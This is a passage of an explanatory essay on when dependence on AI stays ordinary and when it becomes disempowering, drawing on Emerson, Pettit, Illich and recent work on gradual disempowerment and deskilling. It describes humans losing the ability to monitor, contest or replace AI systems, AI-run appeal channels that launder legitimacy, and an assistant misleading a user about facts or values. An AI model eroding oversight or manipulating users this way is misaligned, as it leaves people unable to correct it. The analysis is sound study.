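# Ordinary technological dependence and disempowering dependence on AI

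## What dependence on a technology means, and why AI is compared with electricity

People depend on a technology when they would struggle without it. Most such dependence is old and uncontroversial. Hardly anyone who uses electricity could generate it, and many adults could not do long division quickly without a calculator, yet few feel controlled by the grid or the calculator. People now depend in a similar way on language models, AI systems that learn from text and can answer questions, write, code and increasingly carry out tasks. Some writers expect this to become one more ordinary dependence. Others fear that it could leave people, and eventually whole societies, unable to check what the systems do or to get rid of them. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a surprising amount of it is about what "dependence" means.

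AI is compared with electricity in at least two ways. One comparison is about how to sell AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an infrastructure conference in Washington in March 2026 that he foresees a time when "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water", according to Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026). Customers would pay by the token, the unit of text that a model processes. The other comparison is about what kind of technology AI is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor view it as a "normal" technology, akin to electricity, according to a summary of their essay by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard institute that studies the internet. They object to both utopians and pessimists treating AI as something like a separate species.

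Neither comparison shows whether dependence on AI is harmless. A household that buys metered power relies heavily on its supplier, and whether it can live with that depends on details such as the price, the regulator and the other suppliers in the area. Altman also borrowed the energy industry's old promise of power "too cheap to meter", which the industry never kept. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* points out that if computing capacity falls short of demand, AI companies will have to charge more or leave some demand unmet.

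### Reliance, dependence, delegation and skill

Reliance is using a tool to get something done, whether or not the user could manage without it. A healthy person who takes the lift to the second floor relies on the lift. Dependence is reliance where losing the tool would cause serious difficulty because the alternatives are poor, slow or absent. A wheelchair user on the tenth floor depends on the same lift. How often someone uses a tool is therefore a poor guide to how much they depend on it.

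Cognitive offloading is the use of an outside aid to reduce mental work. The psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert define it as physical action that changes how much information a task requires a person to process, a definition quoted in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Putting an appointment in a calendar is the standard example. Offloading often involves a trade-off. In three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 participants, people who offloaded did better on the task and worse on an unexpected memory test. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also cites work in which offloading freed mental capacity and improved memory for new material.

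Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system instead of doing it oneself, as when a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter of complaint to the landlord and sends whatever comes back. It overlaps with offloading, and in each case it is useful to ask how much of the work the person still does. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) points out that someone who adds two numbers on a calculator still has to know which numbers to add, that addition is the right operation, and how to work the machine. The tenant may have contributed little beyond the wish to complain. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender", taken from the researchers Shaw and Nave, for the extreme case in which a person adopts the machine's answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny.

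Deskilling is losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a tool does the work that would exercise it. For example, a driver who follows a phone's directions for years may never learn the streets of a new town. Medical writers make finer distinctions. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "deskilling" only for the erosion of an ability a clinician already has, and "never-skilling" for the failure to develop an ability because the AI did the thinking that would have built it. It adds "mis-skilling", in which a clinician at any stage of a career picks up the AI's errors and becomes worse while remaining confident.

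Researchers use "dependence" and "overreliance" inconsistently, which affects how their results should be read. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) use "dependence" to mean that people have built a useful tool into their routine, which they do not regard as a problem in itself. They contrast it with overreliance, which is trust beyond what the system can do, and with addiction, which is compulsive use despite harm. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use "overreliance" for something that happens on a particular occasion and "overdependence" for a lasting pattern of substituting the machine for one's own judgment and learning. Each can occur without the other. An engineer who checks every line of a model's code may still struggle to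 work without the model, while a first-time user who believes one false answer has overrelied on the model without being dependent on it.

A person can use AI heavily without being dependent on it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, lists examples that do not count as dependency, including conversations of a hundred messages and regularly consulting AI about many areas of life, so long as the user still functions independently and has other resources to turn to.

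Users define dependence differently from the scales researchers use to measure it. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent, but as a group they did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires, many of which derive from clinical work on addiction. Participants explained what they meant by describing constant use, the appeal of efficiency and the habit of handing tasks over. The sample came from an online panel and a newsletter for interns, so it can't be used to estimate how common the feeling is. The findings do suggest that a questionnaire about craving and distress could miss what these people are worried about.

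### A missing resource or a changed person

People who need glasses read badly without them, but people don't usually conclude that the glasses damaged their eyes. That kind of conclusion is more tempting with AI, because someone who writes fluently with a language model and haltingly without it may have become worse at writing. They may also write as well as they ever did and just miss a useful aid. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) insists on distinguishing between these cases, and rightly argues that a drop in performance when the tool is removed doesn't show which has happened.

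We can estimate how using an AI has affected people's abilities by comparing them with people who have a different history. In simplified notation, let A be a person's score with the AI and U their unaided performance, measured on a matched task with the AI removed. The gap A − U measures how much the AI contributes to the result. Let C be the unaided score of comparable people who spent the same months in some other way, perhaps practising alone or with a differently designed assistant. The difference U − C, averaged over enough people, measures how the history of AI use affected unaided performance.

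Suppose trainee translators score 85 with a model and 60 without it. That 25-point gap does not show whether practising with the model harmed their skill. If similar trainees who practised without the model also score 60, it has done no detectable harm. If those trainees score 70, the AI users have ended up ten points behind. If they score 50, the AI users have learned something from the model, even though their scores still drop 25 points without it. A simple before-and-after test of the AI users would not isolate the model's effect either, since people learn and forget for many reasons.

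The trainees may have fallen behind the comparison group because they improved more slowly than they otherwise would have, rather than because their skills decayed. In medical terms, that would be closer to never-skilling. The distinction hardly matters to someone who must work unaided next week, but it matters a good deal to anyone designing a remedy.

Organisations face a version of the same problem, complicated by the fact that their skill is spread across people who can leave. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the expertise and judgment that an organisation loses by adopting an AI system. Switching the system off may not restore them, though managers often assume it will. By then the skilled staff may have left, along with knowledge that nobody wrote down, and those who remain may have lost confidence in their own decisions. The paper draws on older research about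 automation, including Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators who no longer do the routine work are badly prepared to step in when the machine fails.

Knowing whether dependence on a technology has changed people is not enough to tell whether it is harmful. A hospital that loses power is in serious danger even if every doctor in it is as skilled as before. Most people who own a mobile phone have stopped memorising telephone numbers, and this change in what they can do has done them little harm. To tell ordinary dependence from the troubling sort, one also has to ask what people can still do about the thing they depend on.

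### The abilities to monitor, contest and replace

Dependence on a system is ordinary when users, or others acting for them, can still monitor, contest and replace it, and disempowering when the dependence itself reduces these abilities. They can monitor a system if they can find out what it is doing and notice when it goes wrong, which is easier when its output is easy to check. They can contest it if they have an effective way to challenge an output or a policy and get it changed. They can replace it if they have an alternative that is still usable after accounting for the cost and time of switching. A power cut can be miserable for people whose dependence is ordinary, and a disempowering dependence might be very comfortable, because the distinction does not depend on the amount of inconvenience.

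*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that has legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, but still finds it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper proposes asking whether the organisation could reverse the delegation in practice. Organisations can avoid this situation by keeping independent fallback systems, maintaining their expertise and testing a changeover procedure, all of which make it easier to stop using the AI system.

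Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about individuals with their idea of "governable dependence". They see little harm in handing over many functions, but think people must keep certain capacities wherever others expect them to interpret a system's output, contest it, supervise it or recover from its failure. Someone can formally stay "in the loop" while their practical capacity to do these things changes. The framework doesn't specify which capacities a given role requires, and most of the disagreement is about that.

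The definition also allows for "others acting for them", and almost all ordinary dependence involves relying on such people. Hardly any patient can tell whether a hospital scanner is properly calibrated, so patients depend on technicians and inspectors who can. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that it makes no sense to speak of control without saying who has it and over which level of goal, so they treat individuals, coordinated groups and humanity as separate cases. The level of goal matters too. For example, a tenant may not know how the electricity company worked out the bill and still reliably achieve the larger goal of a warm flat.

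Dependence can exist at one of these levels without existing at another. An employee may have no say over the AI system at work, while the firm could change supplier within a month. Every citizen might be free to stop using a language model in a country whose banks, hospitals and courts could not. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a medical example in which individual clinicians gradually lose their diagnostic ability and departments reorganise their work around the AI with less human oversight. If both happen, patients, who could never check a diagnosis themselves, also lose the people who used to check it for them.

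### Why the distinction might matter: gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest claim about where such losses could lead. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought to run, so they cannot neglect human needs for very long. AI that replaces human work and judgment would weaken both of these protections. Competition would push firms and governments to make the replacement even if many people disliked the result, and a loss of influence in one area would spread to others, as when companies use economic power to shape regulation. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to heed its citizens, as is true of some oil states. Humanity could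 end up unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", perhaps permanently, without any sudden seizure of power by machines.

In this thesis, people are protected because institutions depend on them, whereas with a calculator, people are the ones who depend on something else. Kulveit and colleagues note that the calculator took over arithmetic but left humans to understand when and how to apply it, while AI systems can increasingly do both. Their argument is about the direction of incentives, and it has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual accounts of AI catastrophe and takes their scenario as one of its two targets. Someone who rejects the thesis entirely could still worry about a hospital that cannot switch off its diagnostic software.

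### Several worries in one word

The sociologist Mark Carrigan, in *Why is it a bad thing to be dependent on LLMs?*, starts from roughly the puzzle of the grid and the calculator. Carrigan depends on Google Maps to navigate, on glasses to see and on a phone to remember numbers, and has long made peace with all of them. Dependence on language models still seems to Carrigan clearly bad, though people assume this more often than they give reasons. The blog post offers five:

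- the user never develops a capability that they would otherwise have developed;
- an existing skill withers for lack of practice;
- the user ends up needing a paid subscription to a large technology company, which is uncomfortable in itself;
- that company may later raise its prices or let the product get worse;
- the user no longer has to seek out other people to talk things through with.

The first two are about a changed person, and a test of unaided performance against a suitable comparison group could in principle confirm or refute them. The third and fourth are about the supplier and would apply just as much to someone whose skills were intact, so assessing them requires facts about contracts, prices and rival products, not a test of performance. The fifth is different from both pairs, since a person could keep every skill, have many suppliers to choose from, and still talk to fewer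 people.

Carrigan adds that using a model can help someone now but create problems for them later, so the harms are "anticipated as much as they are actual". This makes the worries harder to test, because a user's satisfaction today is weak evidence that prices won't rise in three years.

Several of the five reasons also seem to fit Google Maps. A large technology company runs it and could make it worse, and *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* cites a study by Dahmani and Bohbot that linked habitual use of satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory. Carrigan accepts dependence on Google Maps but remains troubled by dependence on language models, so the five reasons alone cannot explain the difference. Perhaps the same harms are larger with language models, the skills involved matter more, or people have had longer to get used to Google Maps.

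## Dependence as power: alternatives, mutual need and the right to object

Carrigan's worries about rising prices and worsening products are worries about power, because a supplier can impose unwelcome changes on customers who would find it hard to leave. The sociologist Richard Emerson set out a general theory of this link between dependence and power in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He objected to treating power as a trait that some people have and others lack. Someone may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so saying that a person "has power" means little without saying over whom. Likewise, an AI company may dictate terms to a small customer but have to accept whatever its chip supplier offers.

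### Emerson's equations

Take A to be a company that sells access to a language model, and B a business that uses it. B's dependence on A, which Emerson writes as Dba, rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere. The cost of getting it elsewhere counts too. A rival model that would take a year to install is a poor alternative even if it charges less per token. A's power over B, written Pab, is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome if it tried. Emerson's central claim is that this power equals B's dependence, and that the same holds the other way round:

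Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

The difference between the two, Pab − Pba, is A's power advantage. If the business would collapse without the model, while the AI company would lose little if the account closed, the advantage is large. If the business is also the AI company's biggest customer, the advantage may be close to zero. Emerson stresses that power still exists when it is balanced, and that two parties who badly need each other can each extract a lot from the other.

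These equations are less exact than they look. Emerson describes dependence as proportional to desire and inversely proportional to availability, but adds that the theory specifies only the direction of each effect, and that research must determine how the two combine. Emerson also assumes that power equals dependence. Testing that assumption on AI would require measuring power and dependence separately, for instance by checking whether customers with higher switching costs accept larger price rises.

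A relationship can become unequal because of something that happens outside it. Emerson imagines two children who have only each other to play with and take turns choosing the game. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The child with the new friend now needs the old playmate less and slowly starts to get their own way. Similarly, an AI company that signs a thousand new clients needs each of its old ones less, even if their contracts don't change.

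### Four ways to restore the balance

Emerson thought lopsided relationships were unstable, because they tempt the stronger party to use its advantage and give the weaker one a reason to respond. Since each side's dependence has two ingredients, exactly four kinds of change can even things out. With an AI provider as the stronger party and its customer as the weaker, they might look like this:

1. The customer comes to want the service less. A law firm decides that AI drafts are more trouble than they are worth and goes back to its old templates.
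2. The customer finds other sources. It pays for a second provider, runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on its own machines, or keeps enough staff who can do the work by hand.
3. The provider comes to want more from the customer. Emerson mainly has status in mind, since prestige costs the giver little. A famous hospital might let the provider name it as a partner in advertisements, which gives the provider a reason to keep the hospital happy.
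4. The provider loses its alternatives to the customer. Customers can bring this about by acting together. If all the hospitals in a country negotiate as a single buyer, the provider can't shrug off a refusal. Emerson's own example is the organisation of workers into unions.

These four are not equally attractive to the customer. Giving up on a goal reduces the provider's power, but the customer loses something it wanted, and Emerson connects this kind of withdrawal with the lowered ambitions of people in oppressed castes. The theory also doesn't predict which of the four will happen in a given case. An individual subscriber who can't negotiate, has no prestige to offer and finds every rival equally unsuitable may have no option except to give up on the goal.

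In a further response, which Emerson calls cost reduction, the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. This leaves the imbalance of power unchanged. For example, a company that once refused to share its documents with an AI provider might accept the demand and then decide that it had never cared much about confidentiality. It would feel better but be just as exposed to the next demand. So people who say their dependence on a language model no longer bothers them may have escaped it, or may only have stopped minding it.

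### When the other side needs us too

An electricity company and its customers need each other. The company's cables are worth little if nobody in the area buys electricity, and it can't move them somewhere more profitable. But it doesn't need any particular household. A household's protection is closer to Emerson's fourth operation, because customers confront the company as one body through a regulator, and the company needs them as a group.

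The thesis of gradual disempowerment relies on this kind of need at the scale of whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, say that states came to offer schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. Even a totalitarian government has to recruit its police from the population, and police can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that such pressures may matter more than elections. AI could remove these pressures if it took over much of the work, surveillance and fighting.

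In Emerson's story, AI would be the third child, the new friend of employers and governments. The argument is therefore mainly about institutions depending less on us rather than about us depending on AI, and either can happen without the other. A carpenter who has never used a chatbot would still lose influence if the state stopped needing carpenters' taxes, while citizens who couldn't write a letter without AI might keep theirs for as long as the state needed them to work and fight.

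Kulveit and colleagues describe ways in which dependence on AI and dependence on the state could be connected. If AI displaced most workers and the state supported them out of AI profits, people would need the state more while the state needed them less. State support, the usual remedy for lost wages, would therefore worsen the political problem by giving the government a power over its citizens that it doesn't have over people who earn their own living. People would still be depending on the state, but AI would be the cause.

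Being needed is clearly not enough to protect people. Slaveholders needed the labour of the people they enslaved, and used violence to stop them from withholding it. People who are needed have power only if they can refuse, usually together. It is less clear that being needed is necessary for protection. Kulveit and colleagues point to oil states as evidence that it is, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Rich democracies also pay pensions to millions of people whose labour they no longer require. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly answer that Norway's officials, police and most of its workers are still human, so nobody has yet seen what happens when that changes. History makes it plausible that institutions would treat people worse if they stopped needing them, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that laws and habits formed earlier would fail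 to protect them.

### Domination: power that nobody has used yet

Emerson's theory describes who can get their way, but not when anyone should object. The philosopher Philip Pettit has worked on that question for decades, drawing on a "republican" tradition that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Its central example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. Republicans conclude that the slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment.

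In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent dominates another in a particular choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with another (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. For example, an employer might be able to sack staff for their political opinions but let them say what they like at election time. The staff can speak freely only because the employer allows it, so they lack freedom in Pettit's sense even if the employer never sacks anyone.

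Not every such power is grounds for serious complaint. Pettit focuses on "basic liberties", the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as managing one's own affairs, communicating with others, moving house and entering contracts. People have enough protection in these choices if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Laws provide much of that protection, and social norms can provide some.

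Pettit separates this freedom from self-sufficiency, which is why his theory suits the puzzle about electricity. Tenants who rely on the grid are not self-sufficient, but if the company can't cut off a paying household because it dislikes the tenants' politics, they depend on electricity without depending on anyone's goodwill. A newspaper would depend on a company's goodwill if the company could withdraw its language model whenever it disliked the coverage, however generous the company had been so far.

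Pettit distinguishes an agent who has power over you now from the mere possibility that such an agent might appear. He is replying to critics who complain that his view makes domination inescapable, since any group of people could in principle gang up on anyone. Suppose a business has only one workable AI provider, which can change the terms whenever it likes. The provider already has that power, and the business has reason to object to it however unlikely the provider is to use it. A business with several good providers may fear that one of them will eventually buy the rest. Nobody dominates that business yet, but it should worry about such a takeover in proportion to how likely it is.

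According to Pettit, people can also be dominated without noticing. If so, surveys of how much people feel controlled by AI can't show whether anyone has this kind of power over them.

### Applying the idea to AI

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) uses republican liberty to criticise AI. It adopts Pettit's 1996 definition of domination, in which one party can interfere in another's choices at will and with impunity. Most of Hamilton's cases come from advertising and social media. In one, a man shopping secretly for an engagement ring has to use a private browser window because targeted advertisements might otherwise give away the surprise. He changes his behaviour because of an algorithm, even though no one has interfered with him.

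Hamilton admits that the stakes here are low. The example also shows how easily the concept can stretch to cover almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this problem "cheap domination". A strong neighbour could overpower most people on the street, but it would be odd to call them all unfree. Pettit's restriction to basic liberties helps, since a spoiled surprise doesn't seem to threaten one. More promisingly, Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that basic liberties themselves increasingly depend on AI systems, including some that look harmless.

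In one of Hamilton's cases, Victor Miller used ChatGPT to build a chatbot candidate for mayor, and OpenAI ended the bid by blocking his access. Hamilton grants that this may have been reasonable. A republican would still object that a private company settled a question about who could stand in an election, and that voters had no way to hold it accountable.

Hamilton gives two replies to the objection that users can leave. First, leaving can be too hard, since avoiding advertisements based on the data that Google collects through email and document storage would mean almost giving up the internet, even for work. Second, someone who leaves still lives under politicians and laws that other people's use of these platforms has helped to shape. The first reply is more relevant to dependence, and its strength varies by product. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher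 Frank Lovett once included the difficulty of leaving in his definition of domination. A worker who could easily find an equally good job probably depends too little on their current employer to count as dominated. Roughly the same is true of a casual user who could switch chatbots in an afternoon, but not of a company that has rebuilt its operations around one model.

### Can something without a will dominate anyone?

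Many philosophers think that only an agent with a will can dominate people. Storms and diseases can ruin lives, but we say they dominate people only as a figure of speech, and calculators and markets have no will either. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose argument Hamilton reports, go further and suggest that rule by algorithm could reduce domination, because an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves officials less discretion, and doesn't make harsher decisions out of hunger, as a person might. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, customers must be able to challenge the results, or the algorithm may merely carry out the will of the people who made it.

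That condition contains the standard answer to the objection, which is to look for the people who use the tool to control others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses where software assigns the work, cuts the hours of slow workers and can dismiss them, usually with no means of appeal. On the standard republican view, whoever runs the warehouse dominates the workers, and the software is a source of that power. This seems right as long as the managers could overrule the software. It is less convincing if they can no longer run the warehouse without it, since they may then have nearly as little control over the schedule as the workers.

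Other philosophers think that a social structure can dominate people without any particular person doing so. In the nineteenth century, "labour republicans" pointed out that workers who owned no land or tools could turn down any one employer but not all of them. No specific boss had power over these workers before they took a job, but they still had to work for someone. Defenders of the standard view reply that the structure only helps employers to dominate, but this does not fully account for workers who have no employer yet.

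Some AI systems may, however, have enough of a will to dominate people. On Pettit's test, a system is an agent if it reliably achieves a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. A local council that makes new plans as new dangers arise is one sort of agent, and a team of lifeguards with a fixed drill for each emergency is a simpler sort. An AI system that carries out a long task and changes its approach when something blocks it fits this description far better than a calculator does. But Pettit also thinks that an agent can dominate only if it is aware of its power to interfere, and it is harder to say whether a language model meets that requirement. Philosophers who discuss superintelligent AI tend to assume that it would be an agent, but disagree about how much its power would matter. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) argues that domination by a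 friendly superintelligent AI might not be so bad.

Perhaps the most useful reply is that people can have a legitimate complaint even if nobody is to blame. One of Pettit's own examples is a new technology that makes hard-earned skills redundant. The inventors may have wronged no one, but the workers are now poor and vulnerable, and others can exploit this by offering contracts that put the workers at their mercy. Pettit thinks the workers should complain to the state, because it can put things right. On this view, the absence of a will affects whom people should complain to.

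### Radical monopoly

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich questioned an assumption behind most of these arguments, that having more suppliers makes people freer. He distinguished an ordinary monopoly, in which one firm or brand controls a market, from a "radical monopoly", in which one kind of product becomes the only practical way to meet a need, however many firms sell it. His best-known example is the car. Once a city has spread out along its motorways, with shops and workplaces miles apart, people can no longer get around on foot and have to drive, even if they can choose freely between Ford and Chevrolet.

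Illich's idea shows that Emerson's second operation is ambiguous. A customer who signs up with another AI provider depends less on the first one, but just as much on AI. To find out how dependent people are on AI in general, one has to ask how they could reach the same goal without AI. The labour republicans' workers faced the same difficulty, since they could choose between employers but could not do without one.

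Something similar could happen with language models even if the market stayed competitive. Suppose most job applicants use AI to write long, polished applications, and employers respond by using AI to sort through thousands of them. An applicant who writes a short letter without AI may never reach a human reader. Kulveit and colleagues expect that parts of culture could come to require AI, and compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the courts. No company would have to plan this, and breaking up the largest one wouldn't reverse it.

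A radical monopoly isn't always oppressive. Electricity has one over lighting and refrigeration in most city flats, and few tenants want to go back to candles and ice. But people who live under a radical monopoly can't protect themselves by giving up the technology, so they have to rely much more on being able to object.

### When the right to object is empty

Republican theorists put great weight on the right to object. Hamilton wants recommendation systems to explain their suggestions and let users override them, and wants public institutions, some of them international, where people can challenge what AI companies do. But a channel for objections that doesn't work may be worse than having none.

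Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, calls this danger "legitimacy laundering". Sahoo imagines governments around 2049 that leave much of the allocation of public resources to AI. Citizens can lodge objections in a public register, and auditors appear to review each one, but the auditors are also AI systems and objections almost never succeed. Citizens don't notice this and trust the system more because the process exists, so the government feels entitled to hand over further decisions. Sahoo also argues that as people delegate more, they have more need to challenge decisions but lose the expertise and standing required to do so.

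The tiny success rate in this scenario is an assumption. Sahoo's simulations, in which such registers delay the loss of human control but do not prevent it, also rest on assumed rates of decay. The mechanism is still believable, because an institution can gain trust from an appeals procedure even if the procedure changes no decisions.

It is hard to tell whether a channel for objections has any effect. Sahoo suggests tracking how often people challenge AI recommendations and treating a decline as a warning sign, but people also object less when decisions improve. The share of objections that succeed is also hard to interpret, because a low share might mean that reviewers ignore good objections or that most objections are bad.

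A better test would use cases where the right answer is already known. In a benefits office that uses AI to assess claims, for example, independent experts could pick out a set of decisions that are definitely wrong, mix them with some that are right, and send appeals against all of them through the normal channel. If the channel works, reviewers should overturn most of the wrong decisions and few of the right ones. They should also overturn the wrong ones before claimants lose their homes. If the same mistake recurs, the office should correct the rule behind it, so that the correction also helps people who never appealed.

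The test would also help decide who should hear appeals. Sparks and Jayaram would allow an appeal to go to another automated system, while in Sahoo's empty channel AI systems do all the reviewing. Whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the original system may matter more than whether the reviewer is human. A second copy of the same model is likely to repeat those mistakes, and so is an official who approves whatever the system recommends.

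A channel that fails this test might be merely useless. Sahoo makes the stronger claim that it encourages further delegation. One could check this by comparing offices that introduce an appeals procedure with similar offices that don't. If the offices with the procedure went on to hand more decisions to AI than the others, even though their reviewers still missed most of the planted errors, that would be good evidence of laundering.

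## Which skills can be lost without losing control

Monitoring, contesting and replacing an AI system all take skill. An appeals reviewer, for example, has to know what a correct decision looks like to overturn a wrong one. But these tasks don't require every skill that technology has made unnecessary. Most people can't shoe a horse or set type in hot metal, and it would be strange to say they have lost control of their lives as a result. Most writers on deskilling accept this, but they disagree about which skills people need to keep and who needs to keep them.

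### Losing the stars and gaining GPS

*Who's in Charge?* is mainly a study of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, but its authors, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, also argue that deskilling need not disempower anyone. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that any of these is true:

- the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgments are not true to their own values;
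- their actions, or the actions others take for them, don't fit their values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or push them to rank economic needs above wildlife when that isn't what they really think. Or they might be short of time, ask the assistant to write their public comment, and send something that misstates their position. In the last case, they could have written an accurate comment themselves, and still could tomorrow. The definition counts them as disempowered even though they have lost no ability, because it concerns what happens to people, not what they are capable of.

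People can lose an ability without being disempowered. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS still knows where they are and can go where they want. According to Sharma and colleagues, losing a skill disempowers people only if the skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, judging by their own values or acting on them.

It can be hard to tell which skills are safe to lose, because the answer depends on how well the replacement works. Sailors once had to read the stars to know their position at sea, and they no longer need to because GPS does the job well. The test must therefore be applied to a skill and its replacement together. If the replacement fails or someone tampers with it, a harmless loss can suddenly become serious, even though the person's skills haven't changed.

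The definition also applies to one person in one situation. Sharma and colleagues chose it partly because privacy rules limited them to single conversations. They say that even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense, by understanding the situation and acting on their own values within it. It would seem to follow that nobody would be disempowered in a country whose hospitals couldn't run for a day without one company's AI, provided everyone understood the situation and acted on their own values. Sharma and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they describe the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear as more structural and more permanent, with people having fewer and fewer ways to act on their values at all.

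The individual test misses cases where losing a skill harms a group, as navigation shows. In *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025), an essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah describes how the US Naval Academy, alarmed that an enemy might jam GPS, brought back basic training in celestial navigation after years of neglect. The navy as a whole was worse off without the skill, even though hardly any individual sailor was worse off for being unable to use a sextant. Appiah thinks a few proficient sailors may be enough to keep a fleet on course if GPS fails.

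The number of skilled people a society needs in reserve presumably depends on how many users would lose the tool at once and how soon they would need help. One good navigator can guide several ships, but a dozen retired radiologists could not cover every hospital in a country if the hospitals all lost their diagnostic software on the same morning.

### Lists of skills worth keeping

Appiah considers most deskilling benign. Some skills disappeared along with the equipment they served, as Morse code did with the telegraph. Others are drudgery, such as writing the boilerplate in grant proposals. A neuroscientist Appiah knows uses language models for this and wouldn't mind losing the skill. Deskilling can also open a job to more people. When a Boston bakery replaced its craft methods with touch screens, the work became physically easier and a more varied group of people could do it, although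 the workers earned less and no longer felt like bakers.

Appiah worries about two other kinds of deskilling. In "erosive" deskilling, people rely too much on tools and lose basic cognitive or perceptual abilities, with no compensating gain. They seldom need these abilities but must have them in an emergency. Appiah's example is a pilot who has supervised the autopilot for thousands of hours and freezes when it fails. "Constitutive" deskilling is the loss of capacities that make us human, such as judgment, imagination and empathy. A few specialists can't preserve these for everyone else, because people use them all day. Appiah expects this loss to be undramatic, with shallower conversation and ready-made phrases where people would once have searched for the right word.

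The pilot doesn't fit the definition of erosive deskilling very well, because autopilots bring large gains and flying by hand is a trained skill, not a basic capacity. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), who examine the fear that AI will make us stupid, recommend distinguishing skills from basic cognitive abilities. The pilot might have lost the skill of flying by hand while keeping memory and attention intact. The idea of a reserve is still useful without the rest of the definition, because a tool can be well worth having and also leave people unprepared for when it breaks.

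Constitutive deskilling is less closely connected to control. A society of dull conversationalists could still control its AI systems. Judgment is the exception on Appiah's list, because people who can't judge for themselves what matters will struggle to notice when a system is pursuing the wrong goal.

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, tries to give a more explicit list. It notes that using a robot vacuum cleaner seems fine, but asking a language model to choose whom one should date or to write one's first academic essay seems wrong. To explain the difference, it proposes that people should avoid losing skills that make up individual or collective autonomy. These include the general capacity to make informed decisions over a lifetime, the skills a community needs to reach and maintain democratic decisions, and capacities that AI cannot simulate,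 such as moral thinking.

The abstract names four arguments for this view without setting them out. They presumably go something like this:

1. *Unhealthy dependence.* Someone who can't make a major decision without a model is in a worse position than someone who can't clean a floor without a machine.
2. *An electromagnetic pulse.* A burst of energy that destroyed electronics across a region would leave people with only the skills they had kept.
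3. *The value of autonomy.* People have reason to run their own lives even if a machine would run them better.
4. *The right to an open future.* Adults should not close off choices that a child may later want to make, and a child who never learns to reason alone has fewer choices.

These arguments support preserving different skills. After an electromagnetic pulse, people would urgently want to know how to purify water and grow food, neither of which the abstract mentions. The pulse would also destroy vacuum cleaners, so the argument from such a disaster can't explain why depending on them is harmless. The arguments from autonomy and an open future fit the abstract's list much better, though they give little reason to keep practical skills as a backup.

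The category of things AI cannot simulate seems unstable, because it would shrink whenever AI improved. If a model learned to reason about ethics as well as a thoughtful adult, moral thinking would drop off that part of the list, which is surely not the aim of the proposal. A better reason for people to keep making their own moral decisions is that they are accountable for them, however good the available advice.

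### Governable dependence and capacity dissolution

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues don't list the skills people must keep for their dependence to be governable, because those skills vary by role. A surgeon and a receptionist can give up different ones. They also require the dependence to be observable, which adds to Appiah's worry about reserves, since a hospital that never tests its surgeons without AI doesn't know whether it has a reserve.

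The difficulty is that employers define the roles. Suppose radiologists have lost the skill to overrule their diagnostic software. The hospital could retrain them, or it could remove that task from their job description. Either way, their skills would match their role. Objecting to the second solution requires an independent view of which roles people must continue to fill.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, offers such a view. Yao imagines an AI that carries out every task flawlessly once somebody has specified the goal, and asks what people would still have to learn. This avoids resting the case for human skill on errors that the next model may not make. Yao's answer is that people would still need five capacities:

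- to set goals, and to notice when a measure has taken the place of the purpose behind it;
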